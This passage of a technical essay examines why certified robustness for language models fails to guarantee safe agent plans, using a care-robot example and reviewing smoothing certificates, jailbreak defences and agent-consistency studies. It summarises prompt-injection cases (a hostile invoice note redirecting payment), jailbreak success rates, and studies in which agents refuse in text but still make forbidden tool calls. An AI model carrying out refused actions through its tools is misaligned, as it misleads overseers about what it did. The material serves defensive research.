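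With a misaligned distance, no radius avoids both kinds of error. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. If the radius is smaller than ε*, the model may still mislabel more distant inputs in the same class as x. If the radius is at least ε*, the model must mislabel that nearest input.

A better distance could reduce this mismatch, but Tramèr and colleagues show that a perfectly aligned one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify all inputs correctly, because the nearest example would always belong to the right class. For the care robot, such a distance between requests would already contain the understanding that the planner is supposed to provide. A rougher distance may still be useful, but the result does not show how rough it can be.

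They tested the trade-off on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, shifted and rotated it to fit, and copied over the parts that made the difference. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When the program could change only a few pixels, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images. In those 55 images, an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels had changed. The number of changed pixels is the nearest equivalent of the Hamming distance for words, because it counts changed positions and ignores how much each one changes.

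On images altered so that people read them as a different digit, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time. Two models that had learnt to ignore changes in a few pixels, and so were highly robust to them, agreed with people only 38% and 47% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues tested another team's digit classifier, which had a certificate proving that it labels at least 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within this limit, making 100 by program and 50 by hand. The model gave 96 of the program-made images their original label, but its labels matched those of human labellers on only 63. On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but many of the images it covered no longer showed the original digit.

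Ordinary tests miss this fault because MNIST contains few pairs of different digits that lie close together, so a model can ignore the differences within such pairs and still score well. A planner could do the same if no two of its test orders differed only by a room number. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training reduced the problem, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

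#### The same trade-off in text

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) looked for the trade-off in language models. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack succeeds if replacing words with similar ones changes the model's answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if replacing one word with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. An antonym attack succeeded, for example, in a second task, which was to detect duplicate questions. A model correctly judged two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems to be duplicates, and it still did so, with 97.6% confidence, after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

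They compared normal training with the method that Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in *SAFER* (2020), which trains a model on texts with randomly substituted synonyms. They also tried a balanced method of their own. It pulls the internal representations of a text and its synonym version together, and pushes the antonym version away. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the sentence task:

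| Model | Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER does better than normal training against synonyms but worse against antonyms, and the loss is larger for RoBERTa. The balanced method does better than normal training against both, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other. But it gives up most of SAFER's gain against synonyms and provides no certificate. The antonym figures are a little uncertain because an antonym does not always change the right answer, though Chen, Ji and Evans chose tasks in which it usually does.

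#### Distances between embeddings

Counting edits is crude, and embeddings are a natural alternative. An embedding model maps texts to vectors so that similar texts are close together. Shahriyar and colleagues tested whether texts that are close in this sense give an agent the same task. In one of their examples, an agent must pay an invoice. Changing the payee in the trusted record changes the task, but adding a hostile note to the invoice that asks for payment to someone else does not, because the original payee is still the right one.

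The test used 640 hostile notes that left the task intact and 128 edits that changed it. The threshold for each of four embedding models was set to admit 95% of a separate set of harmless edits. These thresholds rejected 24–45% of the hostile notes and admitted 75–100% of the edits that changed the task. Adding a note moved the embedding further than replacing the payee did. A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. With one embedding model, it rejected all 640 notes but still admitted 32 of the 128 task-changing edits, so those 32 were closer to the original than any of the notes.

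The choice of distance also affected how vulnerable an agent appeared to be. Under one threshold, at least one attack seemed to succeed against Mistral in each of the 64 test tasks. In 38 of them, the only "successful" attacks were cases where the task itself had changed. Shahriyar and colleagues built these cases deliberately and used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the percentages do not estimate how often this happens in practice. The results do show that embeddings can rank distances wrongly in the same way as the Hamming distance.

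### A harmful request with noise attached

A safety detector should often ignore small changes. A harmful request followed by twenty meaningless tokens is still harmful. Because the correct verdict stays the same, the proof about Rooms 18 and 19 does not apply, and a larger radius is better. Erase-and-check relies on this stability when it protects only the verdict "harmful".

This reply is strong, and it also applies to some agents. In the invoice example, the correct payee does not depend on the note, so an agent is right to pay the same person whatever the note's wording or length.

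But that reply holds only if the added text is noise. Chen and colleagues, whose certified detectors have radii of about two tokens, point out that twenty added tokens can turn a harmful request into a safe one, for example by ending it with "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous". A detector that still flags the request then raises a false alarm. For the same reason, they distrust some of their own measurements. Several defences that use random noise seemed to withstand more than 60% of their twenty-token attacks. Because true robustness to additions of that length would be surprising, they take this as a sign that the noise hampers the search for an attack.

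False alarms may be acceptable in a safety filter, but missing a harmful request is more serious. If someone adds "and lock the residents in" to the caregiver's order, the filter should no longer classify the order as harmless. When the output is a plan, there is no safe default to fall back on, and adding just the two words "except 18" cancels a visit.

### Choosing which words may change

One approach is to keep the certificate's mathematics and change the set of texts it covers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* divides the tokens of a prompt into structural and semantic ones. The proof assumes that the attacker leaves the structural tokens alone, and the radius counts only changes to the semantic tokens. This could be the wrong choice for the caregiver's order, because if "18" and "before" count as semantic, the certificate covers exactly the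 changes that should alter the plan.

The care home could instead keep the room numbers, times and conditions unchanged. The remaining changes would be safe to ignore only if none of them affected the plan, but "visit" could still become "avoid". Keeping that word unchanged too would help, but someone would have to understand each request to decide which words matter.

SAFER restricts the replacements instead. Ye and colleagues build a table of synonyms from GloVe, a collection of word vectors, after adjusting the vectors to move antonyms apart. Two words count as synonyms if their adjusted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for every combination of replacements from this table, even if every word in the text changes.

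To obtain it, SAFER makes many copies of the text, and replaces each word at random with one from a list of up to 100 related words. The lists for two synonyms overlap. If the lists for "visit" and "see" have 95% of their words in common, exchanging one for the other changes the mix of random copies by only 5%. For several exchanges, the overlaps multiply, and the vote share of any label changes by at most

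q = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_R

where R is the number of words that may change and o₁ to o_R are the smallest overlaps in the text. The leading label must be ahead of the runner-up by more than 2q. Suppose five words in a request have synonyms, each with an overlap of 0.95, and the others have none. Then q is about 0.226, and with two labels, a vote of 73% is enough. With ten such words, it takes just over 90%, and with fourteen, even a unanimous vote is too small.

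An ordinary BERT classifier labelled about 91% of IMDB film reviews correctly, but a known synonym attack reduced this to 20.1%. SAFER certified the correct label for 87.35% of the reviews. On Amazon reviews, with a smaller network, it certified only 24.92%, still well above the best earlier method's 14%.

SAFER can therefore cover texts at a large Hamming distance, and if the table's synonyms really are interchangeable, it avoids the contradiction with Rooms 18 and 19. But the table's accuracy depends on the word vectors. Numbers are a particular risk, because "18" and "19" occur in similar contexts and may have similar vectors. If the table treats them as synonyms, the certificate guarantees the wrong answer for one of the two rooms. Whether two words are synonyms can also depend on the sentence. Chen, Ji and Evans mention that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in "the whole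 race of human kind".

Some cases are borderline. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an LLM stops labelling a sentence about an airline as positive when "polite" replaces "thoughtful". They treat this as a model error, but "polite" is fainter praise, and readers could reasonably disagree about the right label.

A chain of synonyms can also change an order's meaning. "See" can replace "visit", and "watch" can replace "see". If the system has a certificate for each of the three orders, it must treat "watch Rooms 12, 15 and 18" like "visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18", although a robot could watch the rooms through a camera without going in.

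Even a perfect table would leave out most paraphrases, because it only replaces one word with another. It would not cover "look in on" for "visit", or a sentence reordered to put the deadline first. Ye and colleagues say that the choice of replacement lists is critical and that the way they build the lists may not be the best.

### Shuffled, added and deleted words

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend certification to word order and length. They represent a text as a list of word vectors together with a list of positions, so that they can add a different kind of noise for each kind of edit. Each certificate has its own radius:

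- For synonyms, it adds up how far down the list of similar words each replacement lies. A radius of 200 for a text of 50 words allows every word to become any of its four closest synonyms.
- For reordering, it adds up the number of places that the words move.
- For insertions, it is a distance between word vectors, combined with a limit on how far words may move.
- For deletions, it is a number of words, with the same limit on movement.

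Across three datasets, two models and four kinds of edit, the best certified accuracy averages 90.2%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary models without a certificate. The tasks are classifying news items by topic and reviews as positive or negative.

To certify reordering, the system randomly shuffles words within groups of size λ and takes a vote. The certified radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels. Moving "before 15:00" to the front of the caregiver's request shifts two words by seven places and seven words by two places, a total of 28. If the system shuffles all twenty words together, with no padding, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 20, which is too small to cover this harmless change.

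The formula is too cautious in this case. A complete shuffle erases the original order, so every arrangement of the same words gives the same mix of copies and therefore the same vote. This is a problem for a robot, because "Visit Room 12 before Room 15" and "Visit Room 15 before Room 12" contain the same words, so the vote gives both the same answer. The certificates for insertion and deletion always shuffle the whole text, so they have this defect too. The defect scarcely matters for sorting news. With the strongest shuffling, BERT's certified accuracy on AG News is 94.4%, slightly higher than its ordinary accuracy without shuffling.

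The radius for insertions is harder to interpret because it depends on which word someone adds. With BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, but about 11% of those drawn from its fifty nearest. It does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same if someone adds "today". The radius for deletions is easier to interpret, but a radius of 2 covers deleting "if needed", even though the robot should then bring water to everyone.

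Zhang and colleagues also took texts that had fooled a classifier after edits of these kinds, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether each one was still similar in meaning to the original. It labelled 73% as similar on average, but only 53–63% of the reordered texts. This is a rough test with an old model, but it suggests that many edits in such attacks change the meaning.

They leave out attacks that paraphrase whole sentences because it is difficult to keep the meaning intact. In principle, a paraphrase is a long series of insertions, deletions and replacements. But the rewording at the start of this section needs eleven such edits, and a radius large enough to include it would also include orders for almost any other set of rooms.

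### Letting a language model reword the request

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, use paraphrases as the noise. Their system, SemanticSmooth, asks an LLM to rewrite the prompt several times. The LLM can correct the spelling, put the verbs into the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarise, paraphrase or convert the text to a different format. SemanticSmooth then takes a vote over the answers, as SmoothLLM does. A small network learns which kinds of rewriting to use for each prompt.

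SemanticSmooth works quite well in tests. On the open model Vicuna-13B, PAIR, an attack that writes persuasive prompts in ordinary language, succeeded for all 50 harmful requests without a defence, 46% with SmoothLLM's random character swaps, and 20% with SemanticSmooth. This last figure rose to 34% when the attacker could optimise against the defended system. SemanticSmooth reduced Vicuna's score for following detailed instructions only from 46.8% to 44.2%, but it reduced Llama 2's from 44.7% to 31.1%.

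Some of the seven kinds of rewriting clearly change the meaning, although Ji and colleagues describe them all as preserving it to varying degrees. In one of their examples, changing to the past tense turns the instruction "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer an instruction. Summaries are among the most effective defences against PAIR because they can drop the fictional story that makes the harmful request look acceptable. The network has learnt to use summaries more often for attacks, and milder changes such as spelling correction more often for ordinary prompts. A summary of the caregiver's request could also drop "if needed".

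SemanticSmooth has no certified radius, and its results apply only to the attacks tested. In a masking certificate, a simple formula gives the share of masked copies that two texts have in common. In SemanticSmooth, the corresponding share depends on how an LLM rewrites each prompt. Proving that two phrasings of the same instruction lead to the same vote would require a lower bound on the overlap between their rewritten versions, which Ji and colleagues do not provide.

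## Why does a certified answer not give a certified plan?

Even if the proof is correct and every text within the certified radius expresses the same request as the original, the certificate guarantees only that the verdict, such as "harmless", stays the same. It does not cover the plan the robot acts on.

Let the care home's rest hours end at 14:00, as before. A detector labels the caregiver's request "harmless", and its certificate covers the version that begins with "Kindly" instead of "Please". A planner then reads whichever version arrives:

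- "Please visit…" leads to visits at 14:05, 14:20 and 14:35.
- "Kindly visit…" leads to visits at 13:35, 13:50 and 14:05.

Both plans consist of checking on elderly people and bringing them water, so "harmless" is a fair label for either. But the second plan involves entering two rooms during rest hours, which breaks the contract. The certificate still held, because the detector gave the same correct answer both times. Its proof depends only on the detector's votes, so it would remain valid even if the care home installed a planner whose plans always involved entering rooms during rest hours.

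Judging the plan instead of the request does not help if the only verdicts are still "harmful" and "harmless". SmoothLLM, the defence by Robey and colleagues, returns a random answer from those that agree with the majority vote. If ten altered copies of the request produce ten plans that are all judged harmless, but three would send the robot into rooms during rest hours, the vote is unanimous and the robot still has a 30% chance of breaking the contract.

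### Refusals that do not stop the tools

If an agent refuses a request and also makes no tool calls, there is no plan that could vary. But LLM agents often refuse in their text and still call tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests to each of five open models, once as plain chat and once with tools available. When a model had refused a request in chat, the version with tools still led to a forbidden call, such as retrieving protected patient data, in 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) of cases. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure is weak evidence of safety. The requests in the tool version also named specific tools, so part of the gap may come from the wording. A system prompt with safety reminders reduced the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%, but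 for Qwen only from 63% to 39%.

The mismatch can occur within a single run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found cases in all six where the model refused a request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. 219 such cases remained when the system prompt included safety reminders. They scored the text of the final message, after all tool calls, so some of these models may have fetched the data first and then declined to share it. That would be better than leaking the data, but it would still break a contract that forbids access.

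The two studies show that a proof about a model's refusals in chat would not apply to its tool calls, though neither tested a certificate. A separate filter that discards the request before the agent sees it, such as Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check, avoids this problem, but its certificate does not help with requests that should pass.

### Voting on whole plans

Smoothing could treat the entire plan as the label and let the altered copies vote on it, but the votes rarely concentrate on one plan. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers this approach for models that read images and text. It calls smoothing "essentially useless" if every different answer counts as its own class, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. That number would not matter if nearly all the votes went to one answer.

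A majority certificate needs one answer with a probability above one half. Suppose the robot's plan has 14 steps. It looks up the rest hours, then for each of three rooms it goes there, checks, fetches water if needed and hands it over, and finally it reports back. If each step independently keeps its usual form in 95% of the altered copies, the usual plan appears in only 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% of them, which is not a majority.

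A positive radius requires more than a bare majority. When the caregiver's twenty-word request is masked down to five words, changing one word can shift up to 25% of the votes, so the usual plan needs over 75%. If the planner makes its usual choice 95% of the time at each step, only plans of five steps or fewer reach that share. With several labels, Wang and colleagues require only a lead of twice the possible shift, here 50 percentage points. If every step has a single alternative, the strongest rival differs from the usual plan in one step, and the limit rises to 12 steps. Showing the planner only two of the twenty words would raise the limit to 30 steps, but no planner could keep to its usual choices 95% of the time after reading two words.

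Better models change these numbers a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up

For s = 0.5, this gives 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. They found that GPT-5 could add up numbers from a list for more than 2,100 steps in one go, but that task has one right answer at every step. A planner can be just as reliable and still vary, because it often has several good options.

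The formula also assumes that steps are independent. If they are not, the share of copies that follow the usual 14-step plan can be anywhere from 30%, when no copy departs from it more than once, to 95%, when all the departures fall in the same copies.

Measurements of real agents suggest that their behaviour varies a good deal even when the input does not change. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with identical instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments given to them. The ten runs produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences per task, depending on the model. The models ran at temperature 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness, and most were a year or more old.

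#### Which plans count as the same?

The certifier can also abstain when every plan is good, because equally good plans split the vote. The three rooms can be visited in six orders, all acceptable if every visit falls between 14:00 and 15:00. A planner that chooses among these orders at random gives each a sixth of the votes, so no plan has a majority and the certifier abstains.

The share of good plans does not determine whether a good plan wins the vote. If four out of ten answers are correct and identical, they win when the six wrong answers all differ but lose when those six agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) shows that correctness labels alone generally cannot determine a vote's accuracy, because it also depends on which responses agree. The paper's bounds apply to tasks, such as arithmetic, where all correct responses reduce to the same normalised answer. Plans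 have no such normal form until someone decides which differences to ignore.

One option is to have an LLM read all the responses and select the one most consistent with the rest, as in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023). This works for free-form text, but it replaces the vote count, so there is no vote share to put into a certificate's formula.

Seferis and colleagues still count votes, but they use an LLM to group equivalent answers. The LLM compares each new answer with those already on a list. If it judges the new answer equivalent to one of them, the listed answer gets another vote. Otherwise, the new answer joins the list. They prove that the resulting count still gives a valid lower bound as long as the LLM errs in fewer than half of its judgements. The proof covers two kinds of answer and assumes that the LLM mistakes each kind for the other equally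 often.

That assumption matters for the care robot. Suppose 60 of 100 plans respect the rest hours and 40 do not, but the LLM overlooks the times and puts all 100 in one group. It has misjudged only 40% of the plans, but the unanimous count gives a lower bound of 97% at 95% confidence, although the true share is 60%. The procedure then returns the first plan that entered the group, which may be one of the 40. The procedure also doesn't guarantee consistent groups. An LLM might accept 14:05 and 14:00 as the same starting time, and also 14:00 and 13:55, but only 13:55 falls within rest hours.

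A vote on plans requires a notion of semantic equivalence between plans, which Bensalem and colleagues find missing. A theorem by Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, has the same requirement for actions. They compare two independent runs from the same state and add up the disagreement at each step, giving later steps less weight. A pair of actions scores 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if neither is clear. Let U be the expected total. First actions with different meanings add at least 0.5 to the total, so the two runs start with such a pair with a probability of at most 2U. One group of equivalent actions must therefore have a probability of at least 1 − 2U, which is more than half if U is below 1/4. A vote needs such a majority, but the theorem provides it only for the next action. The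 theorem also assumes that equivalence sorts actions into well-defined groups, while in practice a language model judges which actions are equivalent.

### Changes that add up over a run

Even if the groups were perfect, the certificate would cover only one input, but an agent reads a new input before every action. That input contains the request, the agent's earlier actions, and every tool result and message so far.

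Suppose each action has its own certificate with a radius of 2 words, and someone changes one word in every tool result. The changed words stay in the context, so by the third result there are three, and the certificate no longer covers the next action.

Up to that point, the certificates protect the run. The first action stays the same, so the environment returns the same result apart from the changed word. The second input is therefore still within its radius, so the second action also stays the same, and so on. This holds if the number of changed words in the context never exceeds the radius and the environment always responds to the same action in the same way.

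The union bound accounts for sampling error by adding the certificates' chances of being wrong, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. Fourteen certificates at 95% confidence are all correct with probability at least 1 − 14 × 0.05 = 30%. Raising that lower bound to 95% requires about 99.6% confidence for each certificate. This adds little computation, since covering one changed word in the caregiver's request would take twenty unanimous votes instead of eleven.

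The union bound does not account for what happens after an action changes. The fourteen certificates cover only the inputs of one expected run. If the robot looks up the rest hours for the whole floor instead of Room 12, it gets a different page of the schedule, and its next input may differ from the expected one in hundreds of words. One changed action can therefore leave all later steps unprotected. Some branching is also normal, so each of the eight possible traces of the care robot's plan needs its own certificates.

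*CROP* (2021) handles such branches for agents trained by trial and error. It builds a search tree of the runs that remain possible under attack and finds the one with the lowest reward. It assumes a deterministic environment. If two actions remain possible at each of 14 steps, the tree has 16,384 runs.

#### How early differences spread

In Yagubyan's experiment, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. This is weaker evidence for an early split than it seems, because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average. Abichandani and colleagues found more disagreement between runs in airline service conversations than in a general test of tool use. They attribute this to small early differences that spread, but they did not test that explanation separately. They also note that choosing the most likely token every time does not make an agent repeatable,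 because tool results can vary and different hardware can round numbers differently.

In one comparison, they trained models to be more confident about each token and measured how much progress on a task varied between runs. Variation fell by 44% and 4% in two of the four settings and rose by 32% and 4% in the other two. Each setting had only eight test tasks, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but stability at the token level did not guarantee stability over a run.

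Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more new errors, even if it was large. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. For models that don't reason first, assuming a constant 95% per step is too optimistic.

#### An attacker who adapts

An ordinary smoothing proof compares the noisy copies of two fixed inputs. Over a run, however, an attacker can watch what the agent does and choose the next change accordingly. Because the agent's actions depend on the noise, the attacker's changes do too, and the comparison is no longer valid. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that allows for such an attacker. They certify the total reward of a game, which can stay high even if the agent makes some wrong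 moves, for example in Pong while the ball is far from the paddle. But one wrong step can break a contract, as when a robot carries out thirteen steps correctly and then wakes a resident. Their proof can in principle bound the probability that a run has any given yes-or-no property, such as keeping a contract, but it relies on adding Gaussian noise to numerical observations.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts by multiplying per-turn probabilities. If each turn stays safe with a probability of at least p, whatever safe state the conversation is in, then k turns stay safe with a probability of at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. The paper proves that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, since a system whose turns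 are independent draws reaches pᵏ exactly. The condition is hard to meet because it must hold in every safe state, while a token-level certificate covers only one text and its neighbours, and nobody can certify every possible conversation one by one.

Liu and colleagues also propose a bound of βᵏ, where β is the lowest probability that a turn stays safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe states. By their definitions, β cannot exceed p, because every turn that meets this stricter condition is also safe, yet they present the bound as an improvement for cases where β is larger. Any gain in practice must come from estimating p more cautiously than β. The formal guarantee covers a few changed characters per message (five in the main experiments) and does not cover attackers who steer a conversation by persuasion.

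### Plans with similar texts

Closeness of text is as poor a guide for plans as it is for requests, so a weaker certificate, which might guarantee only that the new plan's text stays close to the old plan's, would not solve the problem.

The care robot's plan can be written as a list with four actions per room, each with its room number, and one starting time per room. Changing the first time from 14:05 to 13:05 alters one entry and wakes the resident of Room 12. Visiting the rooms in reverse order alters eight room numbers without violating anything. Any limit on changed entries that allows the reversed order therefore also allows the visit at 13:05. A distance that ignores the order of independent steps would not count the eight harmless changes, but it would still have to count the single changed time as significant.

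Yagubyan's results suggest that most changed arguments are harmless. Differences in arguments between runs did not predict failure, but differences in the order of tools did. Tasks with a stable order succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. Many of the argument differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. However, the test for success checked only key arguments, so variation in the others could not count as a failure. For a rule about rest hours, the time of entry is a key argument. A distance that weights all arguments equally would mostly raise false alarms, and one that ignores arguments would miss the visit at 13:05.

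The final message to the user is even less informative, because fewer than 5% of these messages matched word for word between runs, even when the tool sequences were identical.

### When a certified answer is enough

Certifying the answer does certify the behaviour if the answer is itself the action. Seferis and colleagues describe a household robot that accepts a short list of commands, such as "base-forward", "gripper-open" and "arm-raise". If the model must answer with one of these commands and the task ends after it, nothing else in the plan can vary. The researchers add noise to the camera image and leave the text unchanged, so the ordinary robustness theory for images applies. If 90% of the noisy images lead to the same command, that command is certified against any image change of up to 1.28 times the standard deviation of the noise.

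A longer task can take the same form if people prepare the plans in advance. The care home could approve five complete plans and let the model choose one by number. The vote would then be over five labels, and each label would determine the robot's behaviour as far as its plan does. However, the robot could do only what someone had foreseen. Certificates for tool choices or structured outputs are meant to relax this restriction.

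The label could also be whether a plan satisfies the contract. A program would check the plan from each altered copy of the request against the rest hours and the list of permitted rooms, and the system would return one that passed. That plan would keep these rules even without a vote, because the program checked it. The certificate would add only that most copies still yield an acceptable plan after a small change to the request, so the robot is unlikely to be left without one.

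## How much do agents' actions change when only the wording changes?

The gap between certificates and contracts would matter little in practice if rewording an order rarely changed what an agent does. Researchers study this by giving a model the same task in several wordings and comparing the results, a method called metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody has a list of right answers, because the tester checks only that two outputs are related as they should be. For two wordings of one task, the outputs should be equivalent.

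de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions each. One version was the original text. The others paraphrased it, reordered the facts, lengthened it, shortened it, put it in an academic or business setting, or added a contrast with a different scenario. An embedding model then scored how similar each solution was to a reference solution. An answer counted as invariant if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score for the original wording.

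| Model | Invariant answers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67.1% | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |

Model size did not predict stability. The most stable model has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion at a time. De Zarzà and colleagues report that larger models are less robust within each family, but by the share of invariant answers this is true only of Qwen3. The larger Hermes model has more invariant answers than the smaller one but also a larger average change, so which of the two is more robust depends on the measure.

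These percentages don't measure how often answers changed. Two different wrong solutions can be equally similar to the reference, and ending a solution in "21 metres" instead of "12 metres" would barely change the score. A correct solution in fewer words might change it by more than 0.05. The models also solved textbook problems without tools, so there were no actions to compare.

An LLM wrote many of the new versions and people validated them, but de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that the added contrasts do not strictly preserve meaning. The versions with contrasts lowered every model's average score, by between 0.088 and 0.449. The percentages match counts out of 152 (19 problems times eight versions), so they include both the contrasts and the unaltered texts. Each version ran only once, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, so some answers would have changed without any rewording.

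### Separating wording from chance

Suppose the care robot visits the rooms in ascending order in 80% of runs and in reverse order in the other 20%, whatever the wording. If a tester runs the original request once and a paraphrase once, the two plans still have a 32% chance of differing (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

Subtracting the rate at which repeated runs of the original request differ does not reliably isolate the effect of wording, because a new wording can also make the agent more or less variable. The robot chooses the ascending order in 80% of runs of the original request, so two of those runs differ 32% of the time. If a paraphrase raises the ascending share to 100%, a run of the original and a run of the paraphrase differ 20% of the time, and subtracting 32% gives −12 points. If the paraphrase instead lowers the share to 60%, they differ 44% of the time and the result is +12 points,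 although the share again changes by 20 points.

The tester therefore needs repeated runs of both wordings. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities of plan i under the two wordings. Let D(p, q) be the probability that one run of each gives different plans, and D(p, p) and D(q, q) the same for two runs of one wording. Then

D(p, q) − [D(p, p) + D(q, q)] / 2 = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The result is zero exactly when the wording leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the two examples, it is 0.20 − (0.32 + 0)/2 = 0.04 and 0.44 − (0.32 + 0.48)/2 = 0.04. A nonzero result means the wording has an effect, but the size of that effect is easier to see from the shares themselves, 80% against 100% or 60%.

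Small samples make the effect of wording hard to measure. With ten runs of each wording, the difference between 80% and 60% has a standard error of 20 points, as large as the difference itself.

Yagubyan's repeated runs suggest that the baseline depends on the request. Agreement on tool arguments averaged 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for deliberately vague ones. A paraphrase that makes an order vaguer could therefore increase the variation between its own runs, and a baseline measured on the original wording would then be too low.

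The repeated runs must also take place under the same conditions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that different retrieved documents or a different list of tools changes those conditions.

A tester with many tasks can split the total variance into three parts: differences in difficulty between tasks, the effect of wording, and variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) sets out this calculation, but its main analysis uses only two parts, so its figure for wording is an upper bound.

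*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measures how much scores vary between identical calls and between paraphrases, although the models it tests judge a robot's progress and are not agents. The researchers asked each model the same question ten times for 300 pairs of a robot's run and an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 between identical calls and 0.52 between paraphrases. Squaring the ratio suggests that repeated-call variation accounts for only about 3% of the variance between paraphrases, so wording clearly mattered here. It would also matter for a contract if such a model decided whether the robot had kept it.

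### Paraphrases and formatting changes

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested which kinds of rewording affect agents most. They used 68 cells, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of running the agent. The ten models were mostly small open ones, and the tasks were arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require evidence from several documents. The agents either reasoned step by step or alternated between reasoning and actions.

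Each question had up to five new versions, all meant to keep the same correct answer. Two changed the content words, by paraphrasing or using synonyms. The other three changed the presentation, by reordering clauses, altering the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. Zhang and Guo found that the final answer differed from the answer to the original question 19.69 percentage points more often after content rewrites than after presentation changes. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

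They had first matched the two groups by edit distance, sorting the new versions within each cell into ten bins and taking equal numbers of both kinds from each bin. The gap stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points when they matched by shared words, embedding distance or change in length instead. So none of these measures predicts how an agent will react to a harmless rewording.

Zhang and Guo report no identical reruns. The gap between the two groups partly makes up for this, because variation between runs cancels out if it is about equal in both. But a gap of 20 points could come from rates of 25% and 5% or of 50% and 30%, and without reruns we cannot tell how much of either rate is due to wording.

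The size of the gap is uncertain for several other reasons. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases, and a slightly larger one checked that they kept the answer. The presentation changes only had to keep the original numbers, units and question words. Any paraphrase that altered the question would widen the gap. When a different LLM re-examined 1,486 of the judge's decisions, it agreed with the judge moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells.

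Without the Qwen models, the gap falls to 11.1 points, which implies a gap of about 40 points for the 20 Qwen cells. But another Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which Zhang and Guo had kept out of the main study, showed a gap of only about 1 point. A separate breakdown of 28 original cells lists 14 without a positive gap, while the main result allows at most four among all 68, so the two counts cannot describe the same measure in the same cells. Content rewrites probably do change answers more often, but 20 points is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

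Zhang and Guo also compared the steps within 1,800 runs of the 14-billion-parameter model. Content rewrites left the first action stable, but from the second to the fourth step, the agent's written reasoning was 6 to 9 points less similar to the original after content rewrites than after presentation changes. They call this "stealth divergence" because a monitor that compares only the first action would miss it.

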